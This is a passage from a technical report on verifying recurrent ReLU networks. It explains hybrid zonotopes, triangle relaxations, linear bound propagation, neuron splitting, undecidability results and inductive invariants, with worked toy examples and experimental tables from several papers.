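4. After the last layer, stack the new state $x_t$ on top of the starting state $x_1$ in the same way.

The result is the state-pair set $S_t$, which contains every pair $(x_1, x_t)$ that the network can produce. For the toy network, $S_2$ is the bent line of the ReLU and $S_3$ is a flat line at zero.

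Finding the exact bounds in the third step would require solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so Zhang and Xu use CROWN, a fast method for propagating bounds. The set remains exact even if the bounds are loose, but it gains unnecessary binary generators for ReLUs that are actually stable. Zhang and Xu say the method works without unrolling, although the set description still grows with each step that contains unstable ReLUs.

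### Running the pairs forward and backward

The verifier can use the same set of state pairs to compute both forward and backward reachable sets. For a forward reachable set, it keeps the pairs whose first entry lies in a chosen starting set and takes their second entries. For a backward reachable set, it keeps the pairs whose second entry lies in a target set and takes their first entries. Both operations are an intersection followed by a projection, so both results are again hybrid zonotopes.

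In the toy network, starting states from −0.5 to 0.5 lead to values of $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5. Going backward, the target $x_2 \ge 0.5$ gives the starting states from 0.5 to 1, and the target $x_2 = 0$ gives all starting states from −1 to 0.

If the target is an unsafe region, the backward set contains every starting state that leads to a violation at step $t$. A solver's counterexample is only one such state. With the whole set, an engineer could see whether the failures come from a small part of the starting region or from most of it, and could keep the system out of those states. Star sets can also be used to recover the failing inputs, but separately for each piece.

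Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for yes-or-no safety questions because the starting set is usually much smaller than the full range of states, so fewer ReLUs are unstable. Backward analysis must start from a region chosen in advance, often the full range, but it is useful when the forward check fails and someone wants to know which starting states cause the failure.

### The search is still there

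To check safety, the verifier intersects each reachable set with the unsafe region and tests whether anything is left. The test is a mixed-integer program that looks for factors satisfying all the equations, with every binary factor equal to −1 or 1. A horizon of $T$ requires $T - 1$ of these programs, one for each step after the first. The solver has to make the on-off choices in these programs because the hybrid zonotope leaves them open.

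Experiments with feedforward networks show that building the set takes little of the computing time. Zhang and colleagues computed 50 exact backward sets for Vincent and Schwager's damped-pendulum example in 0.9 seconds, while Vincent and Schwager's region-walking algorithm took 70 seconds to find the same sets. However, the region-walking algorithm produces an explicit list of polyhedra, while the hybrid zonotope is a system of equations that a solver still has to search. In a second example, a controller with 15 hidden neurons steered a moving mass for five steps. Building the backward sets took 0.007 seconds, and solving the mixed-integer programs took 0.56 seconds, or 80 times as long. Solving the programs proved the system safe, whereas two approximate methods raised false alarms.

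*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that offers hybrid zonotopes as one of several set types. According to the paper, this option works only on small networks for now, because the mixed-integer program is hard to solve.

### Keeping only some of the ReLUs exact

Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of binary generators to a chosen value $N_b$. If a ReLU does not get one, its switch $s$ can take any value between −1 and 1, and the bent line becomes the filled triangle of the usual relaxation. The triangle has area

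$$-\frac{l\,u}{2}.$$

The algorithm computes this area for every unstable ReLU, across all layers and time steps, and keeps the $N_b$ ReLUs with the largest areas exact. A neuron with bounds of −1 and 1 has an area of 0.5. One with bounds of −0.1 and 2 has a wider range but an area of only 0.1, because it is almost always on.

Raising $N_b$ never enlarges the computed set, and the set is exact once $N_b$ reaches the number of unstable ReLUs. With a smaller $N_b$, an overlap with the unsafe region may be a false alarm. Zhang and Xu show the set shrinking across five values of $N_b$ on a network with $d = 10$.

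The area measures only the error at the neuron. Later weights may amplify the error from a small triangle or cancel the error from a large one, so ranking by area can lead to bad choices. Zhang and Xu call the ranking a heuristic and note that the method could use others.

Another way to reduce the error is to choose a description that has a tight relaxation. A hybrid zonotope is "sharp" if making all its binary factors continuous gives exactly its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The exponentially large sets in the earlier paper by Zhang and Xu have this property. Sharp descriptions can be large. In *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025), the relaxed form of a set derived from a feedforward network with 20 ReLUs has 2,047 generators and 1,792 constraints. The compact description of the network itself needs about 100 generators and 60 constraints.

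### The experiment with two carts

The main test of the recurrent method uses two carts with springs and dampers. The state has four numbers, which are the position and velocity of each cart. The controller applies a force to each cart. Zhang and Xu trained one recurrent network with 4 memory units to imitate the carts and another with 8 to imitate the controller, and connected them in a loop. In the starting set, each position varies by 0.5 and each velocity by 0.25.

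They computed the reachable sets up to $T = 5$. The number of unstable ReLUs, which appears to be a running total, was:

| Step | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 |

With the formula above and four generators for the starting set, the state-pair set at step 5 has 40 continuous generators, 9 binary generators and 27 constraints. Reaching step 5 takes four updates of 12 memory units each, or 48 ReLUs, so having only 9 binary generators means that most of the ReLUs were stable. Setting $N_b = 9$ gave the exact sets, and $N_b = 2$ gave larger sets that contained them.

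Zhang and Xu then chose a small unsafe region and computed all the starting states that reach it at step 5. To show the unsafe sequences, they combined these states with the sets reachable from them at each later step. This combination is a plain product of the five sets, so it can also include sequences that mix states from different runs.

The test is very small. Its nine binary factors allow 512 combinations, few enough to try one by one, and its four updates cover 0.4 seconds of motion. Zhang and Xu give no running times, so the experiment shows that the method works but not how far it scales. The results apply only to the learned model of the carts, and a certificate for the real carts would need a bound on the model's error.

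The loop also has no free inputs, so the starting state determines the whole run, and the analysis covers only four unknown numbers however long the run is. In Tran and colleagues' speaker-recognition tests, by contrast, an adversary could change 40 numbers at every step. Hybrid zonotopes could represent such inputs with extra continuous generators, but the wider range of possible memories would probably make more ReLUs unstable and so add binary generators too.

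## What is gained and lost by approximating the reachable set?

An approximate method uses one larger convex set that contains all possible states, so it does not have to consider each combination of on and off ReLUs. A certificate from a sound approximate method is as valid as one from an exact method, but the approximate method fails to certify some true properties.

### Intervals and triangles

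Interval arithmetic, the simplest approximation, is very fast but loses every connection between neurons.

The two-neuron network that finds the smaller of two numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and $x_1$ exceeds $x_0$ by at least a margin $m > 0$, so the first score should be higher. As before, let $(p, q)$ be the memory after the first step. The pre-activations at the second step are $z = x_1 - p + q$ and $-z$. If a verifier can show that $z$ is always positive, the scores are $(z, -z)$ and the answer is right.

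Interval arithmetic uses only the bounds $p \le 1$, $q \ge 0$ and $x_1 \ge m - 1$, which give $z \ge m - 2$. Two numbers between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so this bound is never positive and interval arithmetic cannot certify anything.

The triangle relaxation, which replaces each ReLU's bent line with the filled triangle around it, does better because it still relates each neuron's output to its input. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) was an early paper to add a linear approximation of a whole network to a solver's constraints. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) calls the triangle the Planet relaxation and derives a version for leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

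At the first step both pre-activations range from −1 to 1, so the triangles give

$$p \le \frac{1 + x_0}{2}, \qquad q \ge 0, \qquad q \ge -x_0.$$

The true value of $p - q$ is $x_0$. According to these inequalities, it could be larger than that by up to

$$\frac{1 + x_0}{2} - \max(0, -x_0) - x_0 = \frac{1 - |x_0|}{2}.$$

This error is largest at $x_0 = 0$, where it is 0.5. Therefore

$$z = x_1 - (p - q) \ge x_1 - x_0 - 0.5 \ge m - 0.5,$$

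and the verifier certifies the answer if $m$ is greater than 0.5. It cannot do so for a smaller margin, because the relaxed set then contains the point $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = m$, $p = 0.5$, $q = 0$. At that point $z$ is zero or negative, and the first score is not higher.

The threshold of 0.5 depends on how tightly the verifier computes its bounds. The calculation above fixes the bounds of the first step before it takes $x_1$ into account. If the verifier also used the bound $x_0 \le 1 - m$, the threshold would fall to about 0.38. If it instead took the rough range from −2 to 2 for $z$ and used triangles at the second step too, the threshold would rise to about 1.11.

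Better weights cannot always solve this problem. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers in a way that the triangle relaxation analyzes precisely. Relaxations that treat several neurons of a layer together do not have this limit. In the two-neuron network, $p - q = x_0$ holds for every input, so it also holds throughout the smallest convex set that contains every reachable $(x_0, p, q)$. A verifier that used this set would certify every positive margin. However, such sets require a lot of computation when the group of neurons is large.

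Tran and colleagues' approximate star method encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle, which adds one coefficient and three inequalities to the star instead of splitting it. A memory of $d$ neurons therefore adds at most $d$ coefficients and $3d$ inequalities per step for the ReLUs, plus the coefficients for the new input.

### Propagating linear bounds

Even with a single star, the verifier has to solve many linear programs to find the neurons' ranges. Linear bound propagation avoids them. It gives each activation one line that is always above it and one that is always below it. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended the method from feedforward to recurrent networks. To find an upper bound on an output, it works backward through time:

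1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the final memory values.
2. Replace each memory value by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Write the pre-activations in terms of the previous memory and the current input, and collect the weights.
4. Repeat until only the inputs and the starting memory are left.

The result is a single linear function of the inputs. If each input can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the function's maximum is its value at the original input plus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The verifier computes a lower bound the same way, with the upper and lower lines swapped. The lines depend on the range of each pre-activation, so the verifier must first run the same procedure for every earlier step.

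In the two-neuron network, we need a lower bound on $z = x_1 - p + q$. The upper line for $p$ is $(1 + x_0)/2$. For $q$ we can use any lower line $-\lambda x_0$ with a slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which gives

$$z \ge x_1 - \frac{1 + x_0}{2} - \lambda x_0.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ the right side is $x_1 - x_0 - 0.5$, so the method needs a margin above 0.5, as the full triangle does. With $\lambda = 0$ it needs a margin above 1, because the bound is $m - 1$ at $x_0 = -1$ and $x_1 = m - 1$. The lower line therefore has to be chosen to suit the property being verified.

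Ko and colleagues use these bounds to find the largest $\varepsilon$ for which they can certify a classification. They start with a guess, raise $\varepsilon$ if the proof succeeds and lower it if the proof fails. They also ran an attack that searches for a small change that does alter the answer. The smallest harmful change must lie between the two figures. The following averages are for networks with $d = 32$ that read an image of a handwritten digit in slices:

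| Steps | Certified change | Change found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |

The certified change falls by more than half between 4 and 14 steps, while the smallest successful change the attack found rises slightly. The attack may have missed smaller ones, and each row is a separately trained network, but the most likely explanation is that the bounds become looser as the sequence gets longer.

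### How errors build up over time

To see how the error from one step feeds into the next, suppose the two-neuron network keeps running after the second step and receives a new number between −1 and 1 at each step.

The difference between the two memory values is always the latest input minus the previous difference. If every input happens to be zero, the true difference stays at zero. A verifier that has prepared its triangles for all inputs between −1 and 1 will allow other values. At step $t$ the pre-activations range from $-t$ to $t$, and for a pre-activation $z$ the triangles allow a difference of up to $(t + |z|)/2$. With a zero input, $|z|$ can be as large as the error from the step before. The largest false difference $E_t$ therefore follows

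$$E_t = \frac{t + E_{t-1}}{2}, \qquad E_0 = 0,$$

which gives 0.5, 1.25, 2.125 and 3.0625 for the first four steps. In general $E_t = t - 1 + 2^{-t}$. At the fourth step, the new triangles alone would cause an error of 2, and the error carried over from the third step adds another 1.06.

The verifier's interval for each pre-activation is exact throughout this example, because some input sequence reaches each endpoint, $-t$ and $t$. But the intervals don't record which inputs produce which memory, and robustness proofs depend on that information.

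Errors do not grow this way in every network. Small recurrent weights shrink them and large weights amplify them, and a stable neuron adds no error of its own. The speaker-recognition results of Tran and colleagues vary accordingly. The table gives the number of test inputs, out of 25, that the approximate star method certified in its most precise setting:

| Memory neurons | $T = 5$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 15$ | $T = 20$ |
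|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| 2 + 2 (two layers) | 23 | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| 4 + 2 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| 8 | 22 | 17 | 20 | 17 |

The network with two layers of two neurons loses most of its certificates between 10 and 15 steps, while the one with a single layer of four loses none overall. These tests repeat the same input at every step, which may make certification easier because the memory can settle into a region where few ReLUs are unstable. Some certificates may also be missing because the network actually fails in those cases, so no method could certify them.

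### Choosing better bounds

In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) present PROVER, a verifier that adapts its bounds to the property being proved. They developed it for LSTM networks, whose gates multiply one smooth curve by another. The product forms a curved surface over a rectangle of possible inputs, which the verifier must bound with one plane below and another above.

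To find the lower plane, PROVER samples 100 points on the surface and solves a small linear program for the plane that lies as close as possible below all of them. The surface may dip below this plane between the sampled points, so PROVER uses the derivatives to calculate the largest violation exactly and lowers the plane by that amount, which makes the plane a sound lower bound.

As with the slope $\lambda$ above, the plane that fits one neuron best may not be the best one for the final proof. PROVER computes five candidate planes, one from samples of the whole rectangle and four from samples of triangular parts of it. Each candidate is a valid bound over the whole rectangle, so any weighted average of them is too. The tool adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or it runs out of attempts. In a small example from the paper, the proof must show that the correct score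 exceeds the wrong one. The best-fitting planes guarantee only that the difference is at least −0.11, while the adjusted planes guarantee at least 0.01.

Ryou and colleagues tested both versions on the first 100 digit images that each network classified correctly, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.01:

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | Fixed planes | Adjusted planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
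| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% |

Adjusting the planes makes up for the errors from extra layers, but not for those from extra steps. With seven steps, both versions certify far fewer images than with four. In another test, Ryou and colleagues let only one slice of the image change at a time and could certify larger changes to late slices than to early ones, because an error in the first slice passes through every later step.

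PROVER is also faster than POPQORN. For changes to the first of seven slices, it took an average of 65 seconds per image with fixed planes and 348 seconds with adjusted ones, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds.

In the same paper, Ryou and colleagues tested interval arithmetic on a speech classifier that first converts the sound wave into frequencies, a step that involves squares and logarithms. When they used intervals instead of linear bounds for those two operations, the share of recordings they could certify fell from 86% to 61% for a very quiet disturbance and from 70% to 20% for a louder one.

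*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) introduced a different way to choose the two planes. Together with the sides of the rectangle, the planes enclose a prism with slanted ends. The paper's tool, DeepPrism, looks for the planes that minimize a combination of the prism's height at its centre and the tilt of its ends.

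Minimizing the height at the centre brings each plane as close as possible to the surface on average, because the volume between two planes over a rectangle equals the rectangle's area times the height at the centre. PROVER also minimizes this average distance but estimates it from sampled points, so the main addition is the penalty on tilt.

The penalty can help a great deal when each bound uses only one plane. On digit images with changes of up to 0.012, DeepPrism raised the share of certified images from 45% to 83% for a network with 32 units and four steps, and from 14% to 53% with seven steps, but on the two speech datasets the gains were at most three percentage points. When both tools combined several planes, the difference between them was small, and dividing the rectangle more finely mattered more. For one two-layer network and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose from 20% with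 four triangles to 64% with sixteen rectangles.

The prism method does not apply to the ReLU networks that most of this report is about, because a ReLU has no product of curves to enclose. The triangle is already the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so to get tighter bounds, a verifier has to relax several neurons together or split some of them.

### Splitting a few neurons

In the two-neuron network, one split is enough. As in the exact analysis, splitting on the sign of $x_0$ settles both neurons at the first step and gives the memory $(x_0, 0)$ or $(0, -x_0)$. In both cases $p - q = x_0$ exactly, and

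$$z = x_1 - x_0 \ge m > 0.$$

The second step now has no unstable ReLUs, and the verifier certifies every positive margin. It can skip the exact method's two further splits because it is handling only inputs with $x_1 > x_0$.

Lin and Hong's 2026 method makes a limited number of such splits. It first runs POPQORN-style linear bound propagation. If the proof fails, the method chooses an unstable neuron at one step, splits its range at zero, and recomputes the bounds for all later steps in both branches. It keeps splitting neurons in any branch that still fails until it has proved every branch or used up its budget.

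The method chooses which neurons to split by using SHAP to estimate how much each one contributes to the score of the network's answer. It keeps the five unstable neurons with the largest contributions and splits those from the earliest steps first, because a tighter bound at one step improves the bounds at every later step. Splitting five neurons in every branch takes $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ splits, which is the limit.

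Lin and Hong tested ReLU networks with $d$ from 16 to 128 on two kinds of sequence: small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset, cut into slices, and the pen strokes of handwritten digits. They used the first 50 samples of each dataset. For each sample they raised the permitted change in steps of 0.001 until the plain bounds first failed, then tried to prove the same case with splitting. They call the sample "recovered" if this second attempt succeeds. The table gives the number of recovered samples:

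| Dataset | $T$ | $d = 16$ | $d = 32$ | $d = 64$ | $d = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| CIFAR10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 6 |

All 50 samples reached the second attempt in every setting except three of the shorter CIFAR10 ones, where the plain bounds never failed for 3 to 7 of the samples.

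Splitting clearly helps with short sequences, but the benefit shrinks as they get longer. For $d = 128$ on CIFAR10, the number of recovered samples falls from 25 at length 8 to 4 at length 32. The budget stays at five neurons per sample, while the unrolled memory grows from 1,024 to 4,096 ReLUs. Lin and Hong likewise attribute the decline to the fixed number of splits, which removes a smaller share of the error when more of it has accumulated.

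A recovered sample is a modest gain. Splitting proved robustness only at the first level of change where the plain bounds failed, 0.001 above the last level they certified, and the count does not show how much further the method could have gone. The starting bounds are also weaker than the full triangle, because Lin and Hong bound an unstable ReLU with two parallel lines, and the band between them has twice the triangle's area. A method based on full triangles might have certified some of these cases without splitting. But each of their splits leaves the bounds of the other neurons at the same step unchanged, so it gains less than the split on $x_0$ above, which settled both neurons at once.

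With unlimited compute, a verifier could split every unstable ReLU and track the resulting constraints, but this would be the exact star method, with its exponential number of pieces. Approximating with a few splits, or using a hybrid zonotope that keeps only some ReLUs exact, falls between that method and approximation without splits.

### What "unknown" means

An auditor who gets an "unknown" verdict can't tell from it whether the network has a real fault or the approximation is too loose. Sometimes the auditor can find out by running the network. In the two-neuron example with a margin of 0.3, the triangle relaxation fails because it allows the scores (−0.2, 0.2) at the point $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 0.3$. The real network classifies this input correctly, with scores (0.3, −0.3), so the point is a false alarm. If the network had misclassified it, the point would have been a real counterexample.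 Other inputs might still fail, so to prove the property the auditor would have to tighten the bounds, split some neurons, or use an exact method.

An "unknown" verdict is also not evidence that a fault is likely. On the network with 8 memory neurons at 20 steps, Tran and colleagues' fastest setting certified 9 of the 25 inputs in an average of 0.07 seconds, and their most precise setting certified 17 in about 11 seconds. The network is therefore robust around at least eight of the inputs for which the fastest setting returned "unknown".

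For this reason, the share of certified inputs is a lower bound on the share that are robust. A network with fewer certificates than another may be less robust, or it may just be harder to analyze. If an audit reports that a tool certified 9 of 25 inputs, the reader also needs to know which relaxation the tool used, how much time it had, and whether anyone searched the other 16 for counterexamples.

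## Can a property be certified for sequences of any length?

Most of the methods described so far need a value of $T$ before they start, and a certificate for 20 steps does not cover step 21. To cover every length, a verifier needs an argument that holds at one step and carries over to the next. For some networks, this argument takes only a few lines, but no algorithm can settle the question for every network.

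### A ReLU network can run any program

The proof of this limit makes a network simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two counters that hold whole numbers and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another instruction depending on whether a counter is zero. With suitably encoded data, such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it will ever stop.

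Hyötyniemi (1996), in *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how to build a ReLU network that runs programs of this kind. One neuron holds each counter, and one neuron stands for each line of the program. The neuron for the current line has the value 1, and those for the other lines have the value 0. The weights can work as follows:

- Each counter neuron feeds its value back to itself, so it keeps its number. A line that adds 1 feeds into it with weight +1, and a line that subtracts 1 does so with weight −1. ReLU stops the counter at zero.
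- The neuron for each of these lines also passes its 1 to the neuron for the next line.
- The instruction "if $V$ is not zero, go to line $j$" needs two extra neurons. When its line is active, one of them becomes 1 and the other becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - V)$, which is 1 if $V = 0$ and 0 otherwise. At the next step, line $j$ receives the first value minus the second, and the line after the jump receives the second.

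Hyötyniemi's example program moves a number from $X$ to $Y$ by subtracting 1 from $X$ and adding 1 to $Y$ until $X$ is zero. It needs seven neurons: two for the variables, three for the lines and two for the jump. With the weights above, each pass takes four steps and the final check takes two, so a network that starts with $X = 3$ comes to rest after 14 steps.

No verifier can always tell whether a given neuron will ever become positive. If one could, it could check the neuron for a program's last line and so determine whether the program finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every program. Hyötyniemi adds that no general test for the stability of such systems can exist either.

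Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, had already proved a similar result for the activation function $\mathrm{sat}(z)$, which equals $z$ between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. A neuron that never exceeds 1 cannot hold a large counter, so they store a string of bits as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero bit and the digit 3 for a one bit. The string "10" becomes $3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16$. If $q$ is the stored fraction, $\mathrm{sat}(4q - 2)$ is the first bit, here $\mathrm{sat}(1.25) = 1$. The operation $4q - 3$ then removes that bit and leaves $1/4$, the code for "0". The unused digits leave a gap between the codes of strings that start with different bits, so a continuous function can tell them apart. Two such strings can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

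Their construction needs 1,058 neurons for a universal machine, which can run any program it receives as data. Since $\mathrm{sat}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$, about twice as many ReLU neurons can do the same. So even for a single fixed network of about 2,100 ReLU neurons, no algorithm can take any starting memory and determine whether a particular neuron will ever leave zero.

Systems with very few state variables are no exception. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, use a feedforward network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and feed its outputs back as its next inputs. The three numbers are the two counters and the current line $c$. To test whether $c$ is at line $\ell$, a network can compute

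$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(c - \ell + 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c - \ell)\big),$$

which is 1 if $c = \ell$ and 0 for every other whole number. All the weights are whole numbers and there is only one starting state, yet reachability is still undecidable.

Limiting the number of steps restores decidability, but a large limit can still make the problem very hard. Bournez and colleagues show that for their blocks of width four, the problem is NEXP-complete when difficulty is measured against the number of digits in the step limit $T$. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and a limit of a million steps takes only seven digits to write. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks. The original theorem states that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of the function a program computes.

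### What remains possible for one small network

These results show that no single algorithm can answer correctly for every network. A particular network may still have a short proof of safety, and a verifier may find it.

Violations are also easier to establish than safety. If linear constraints describe the inputs and the bad region, an exact verifier can check one step, then two, then three, and will eventually find any violation that exists. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that such a search works for a broad class of controlled systems, including one similar to linear hybrid automata. If the system is safe, however, the search never ends, so proving safety requires another method.

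Real hardware removes the undecidability in principle. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that the power to simulate any computer relies on infinite precision and unlimited computing time. A memory of 16 numbers with 32 bits each has at most $2^{512}$ states, or about $10^{154}$, which is finite but too many for any verifier to check one by one. Weiss and colleagues also show that ReLU networks with finite precision can easily count, and a network that counts its inputs has no useful fixed bound on its memory.

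### Three conditions for an invariant

The usual way to prove safety for all lengths is to find a safe inductive invariant. This is a set of memories that meets three conditions:

1. It contains every starting memory.
2. From any memory in the set, every allowed input leads to another memory in the set.
3. It contains no bad memory.

By the first two conditions, the memory can never leave the set, and by the third it can therefore never be bad.

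Take a single neuron that keeps half of its old value and adds the new input:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_t + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0, \qquad -1 \le x_t \le 1.$$

Suppose any value above 3 is bad. The interval from 0 to 2 contains the starting value 0. If $h_t$ is in this interval, the next value is at most $0.5 \cdot 2 + 1 = 2$, and ReLU keeps it from falling below 0. Every value therefore stays between 0 and 2, so the neuron is safe for sequences of any length.

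Only the second condition involves the weights, and it concerns a single step. A solver can check it with one copy of the memory layer, however long the sequence is.

Finding the set is the hard part. The interval from 0 to 1.5 fails, because 1.5 can lead to 1.75. An interval from 0 to $c$ meets the second condition exactly when $0.5c + 1 \le c$, so any $c$ from 2 to 3 works here. The property may still be true when a candidate fails, so the verifier has to try another set.

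Some networks have no bounded invariant. Jacoby and colleagues' toy network has none because its memory can grow past any limit, and the two-neuron network has none if it keeps running. A proof for such a network must use a bound that grows with time.

### Bounds that grow with time

Jacoby and colleagues build their tool, RnnVerify, on bounds of this kind. Let $m$ be the memory just before step $t$. The tool looks for numbers $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_u$ such that

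$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \le m \le \alpha_u\,(t-1).$$

It then replaces the recurrent network with a feedforward one that represents a single step at an unspecified time, with the memory and $t$ as inputs. This "snapshot" network has only one more neuron than the original, whatever the value of $T$.

With the bound $m \le 3(t-1)$, RnnVerify needs two solver queries to show that the earlier toy network, which adds each input to its memory, cannot reach an output of 16 within five steps. The first checks that if $m \le 3(t-1)$ and the input is at most 3, the new memory is at most $3t$, as the bound requires for the next step. The second searches for a $t$ between 1 and 5, an allowed input and an $m$ within the bound that together give an output of 16 or more. No such combination exists, because $m$ is at most 12 and the output is therefore at most 15.

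For a single memory neuron, RnnVerify finds $\alpha_u$ by binary search. If the bound fails the first query, it is too tight, so the tool raises $\alpha_u$. If the bound passes but is too loose to prove the property, the tool lowers $\alpha_u$.

Several memory neurons make the search harder because their bounds depend on one another. In an example adapted from the paper, one neuron adds two memories $m_1$ and $m_2$ and subtracts an input between −3 and 3. If $m_1 \le 8(t-1)$ and $m_2 = 0$, the new value is at most $8(t-1) + 3$, which is below $8t$, so the bound on $m_1$ still holds at the next step. But if $m_2$ can grow up to $2(t-1)$, the new value can reach $10t - 7$, which exceeds $8t$ from the fourth step on. RnnVerify therefore treats all the $\alpha$ values as unknowns in one mixed-integer program and solves for the tightest bounds that satisfy all the conditions together.

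This program must include the conditions for every step up to a chosen maximum, so the method still depends partly on $T$. The maximum matters in the example because, with $m_2 \le \alpha_2(t-1)$, the bound on $m_1$ carries over only if $\alpha_1 \ge 3 + \alpha_2(t-1)$, and no fixed $\alpha_1$ satisfies this for every $t$ unless $\alpha_2$ is zero. A certificate from RnnVerify therefore covers only lengths up to the maximum, although the queries that check it stay the same size.

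Straight-line bounds can also be much too loose. For the neuron that halves its memory, the tightest such bound is $m \le t - 1$, because the first input alone can bring the memory to 1. This bound proves that the value stays at or below 3 for only the first five steps, whereas the fixed interval from 0 to 2 proves it for every step.

Jacoby and colleagues saw the same weakness in their experiments on speaker-recognition networks, where RnnVerify proved fewer cases for longer sequences. They explain that the bounds keep growing while the neurons' values typically do not. Of the 2,850 questions about the six larger networks, RnnVerify proved 1,919, or 67%, and could not settle the rest. (Tran and colleagues reported 2,191 for the tool in their later comparison.) The median time was 5.4 seconds, the average 49 seconds and the longest 5,701 seconds. Checking candidate bounds with Marabou, the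 solver behind the tool, took 85% of the total time.

In a separate test, the tool returned a result for a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds. That test used the small network for which Tran and colleagues later found counterexamples at 20 steps, so we should not take the result as a proof. The queries also fell short of full robustness because they covered only whether the speaker with the second-highest score could overtake the winner, not whether any of the other 18 speakers could. This may explain some of the counterexamples, if one of those 18 wins in them.

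### A network that decides which way dots are moving

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), Zhang, Shinn and colleagues combined invariants with exact reachability on a network from neuroscience. In the random-dot task, a person or animal watches dots that move in random directions but drift slightly left or right on average, then looks in the direction of the drift. Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on the same task and compare them with brain recordings.

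The network has $d = 7$ and runs for 110 steps. One input carries the evidence, a noisy number whose sign gives the direction, and the other switches from 0 to 1 when it is time to respond. The run has three phases, which the paper calls modes of operation:

| Phase | Steps | Evidence | Response signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulus | 50 | varies | 0 |
| Response | 50 | 0 | 1 |

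The network chooses one side if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5, and the other if they are all at most −0.5. Every input in the fixation phase is known, so the verifier can run the network through that phase once and start from the resulting memory. The other 100 steps still involve 700 ReLU decisions. Zhang and colleagues also trained the network to be easier to verify, which greatly reduced its size without hurting its performance.

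The basic method propagates polyhedra exactly. At each step, a mixed-integer solver lists the ReLU on-off patterns that can occur within a polyhedron, and the verifier cuts the polyhedron into one piece per pattern. Before propagating a piece further, the verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound the final outputs. If these bounds prove the property for that piece, the verifier can drop it.

Two additions limit the number of polyhedra. One is to merge and refine: once there are more than 50 polyhedra, the verifier replaces those that came from the same parent with their convex hull. If a merged set leads to an ambiguous result, it goes back to the exact polyhedra from just before the merging began and continues from them. This process always ends, because each round replaces at least one merged set with exact polyhedra and there are finitely many of those.

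The other addition is to look for an invariant within a phase, while the limits on the inputs stay the same:

1. Take a polyhedron $P$ and compute the set $Q$ of memories that the network can reach from it in one step.
2. If $P$ contains $Q$, then $P$ is inductive.
3. Otherwise, move the faces of $P$ outward until it does contain $Q$, and repeat with the larger polyhedron.
4. If the polyhedron grows until the verifier can no longer show that it is safe, give up, advance the original polyhedron by one exact step, and try again from the resulting pieces.

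Once the verifier has found a safe invariant, it can stop following the pieces inside it. If the invariant is for the stimulus phase, those pieces also stay safe under a longer stimulus, although Zhang and colleagues tested only 50 steps.

The first property was that the network chooses the correct side whenever the evidence at every step lies within a given range, all positive or all negative. They checked 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes each, and compared their methods with the star sets of NNV. The table gives the number of ranges that each method settled:

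| Method | Easy (19) | Hard, positive (8) | Hard, negative (3) | Average time, hard positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact polyhedra | 19 | 4 | 0 | 3,105 s |
| With merging and refinement | 19 | 7 | 0 | 2,217 s |
| With invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 | 1,134 s |
| NNV, exact | 16 | 0 | 3 | 6,000 s (limit) |
| NNV, approximate | 19 | 3 | 3 | 449 s |

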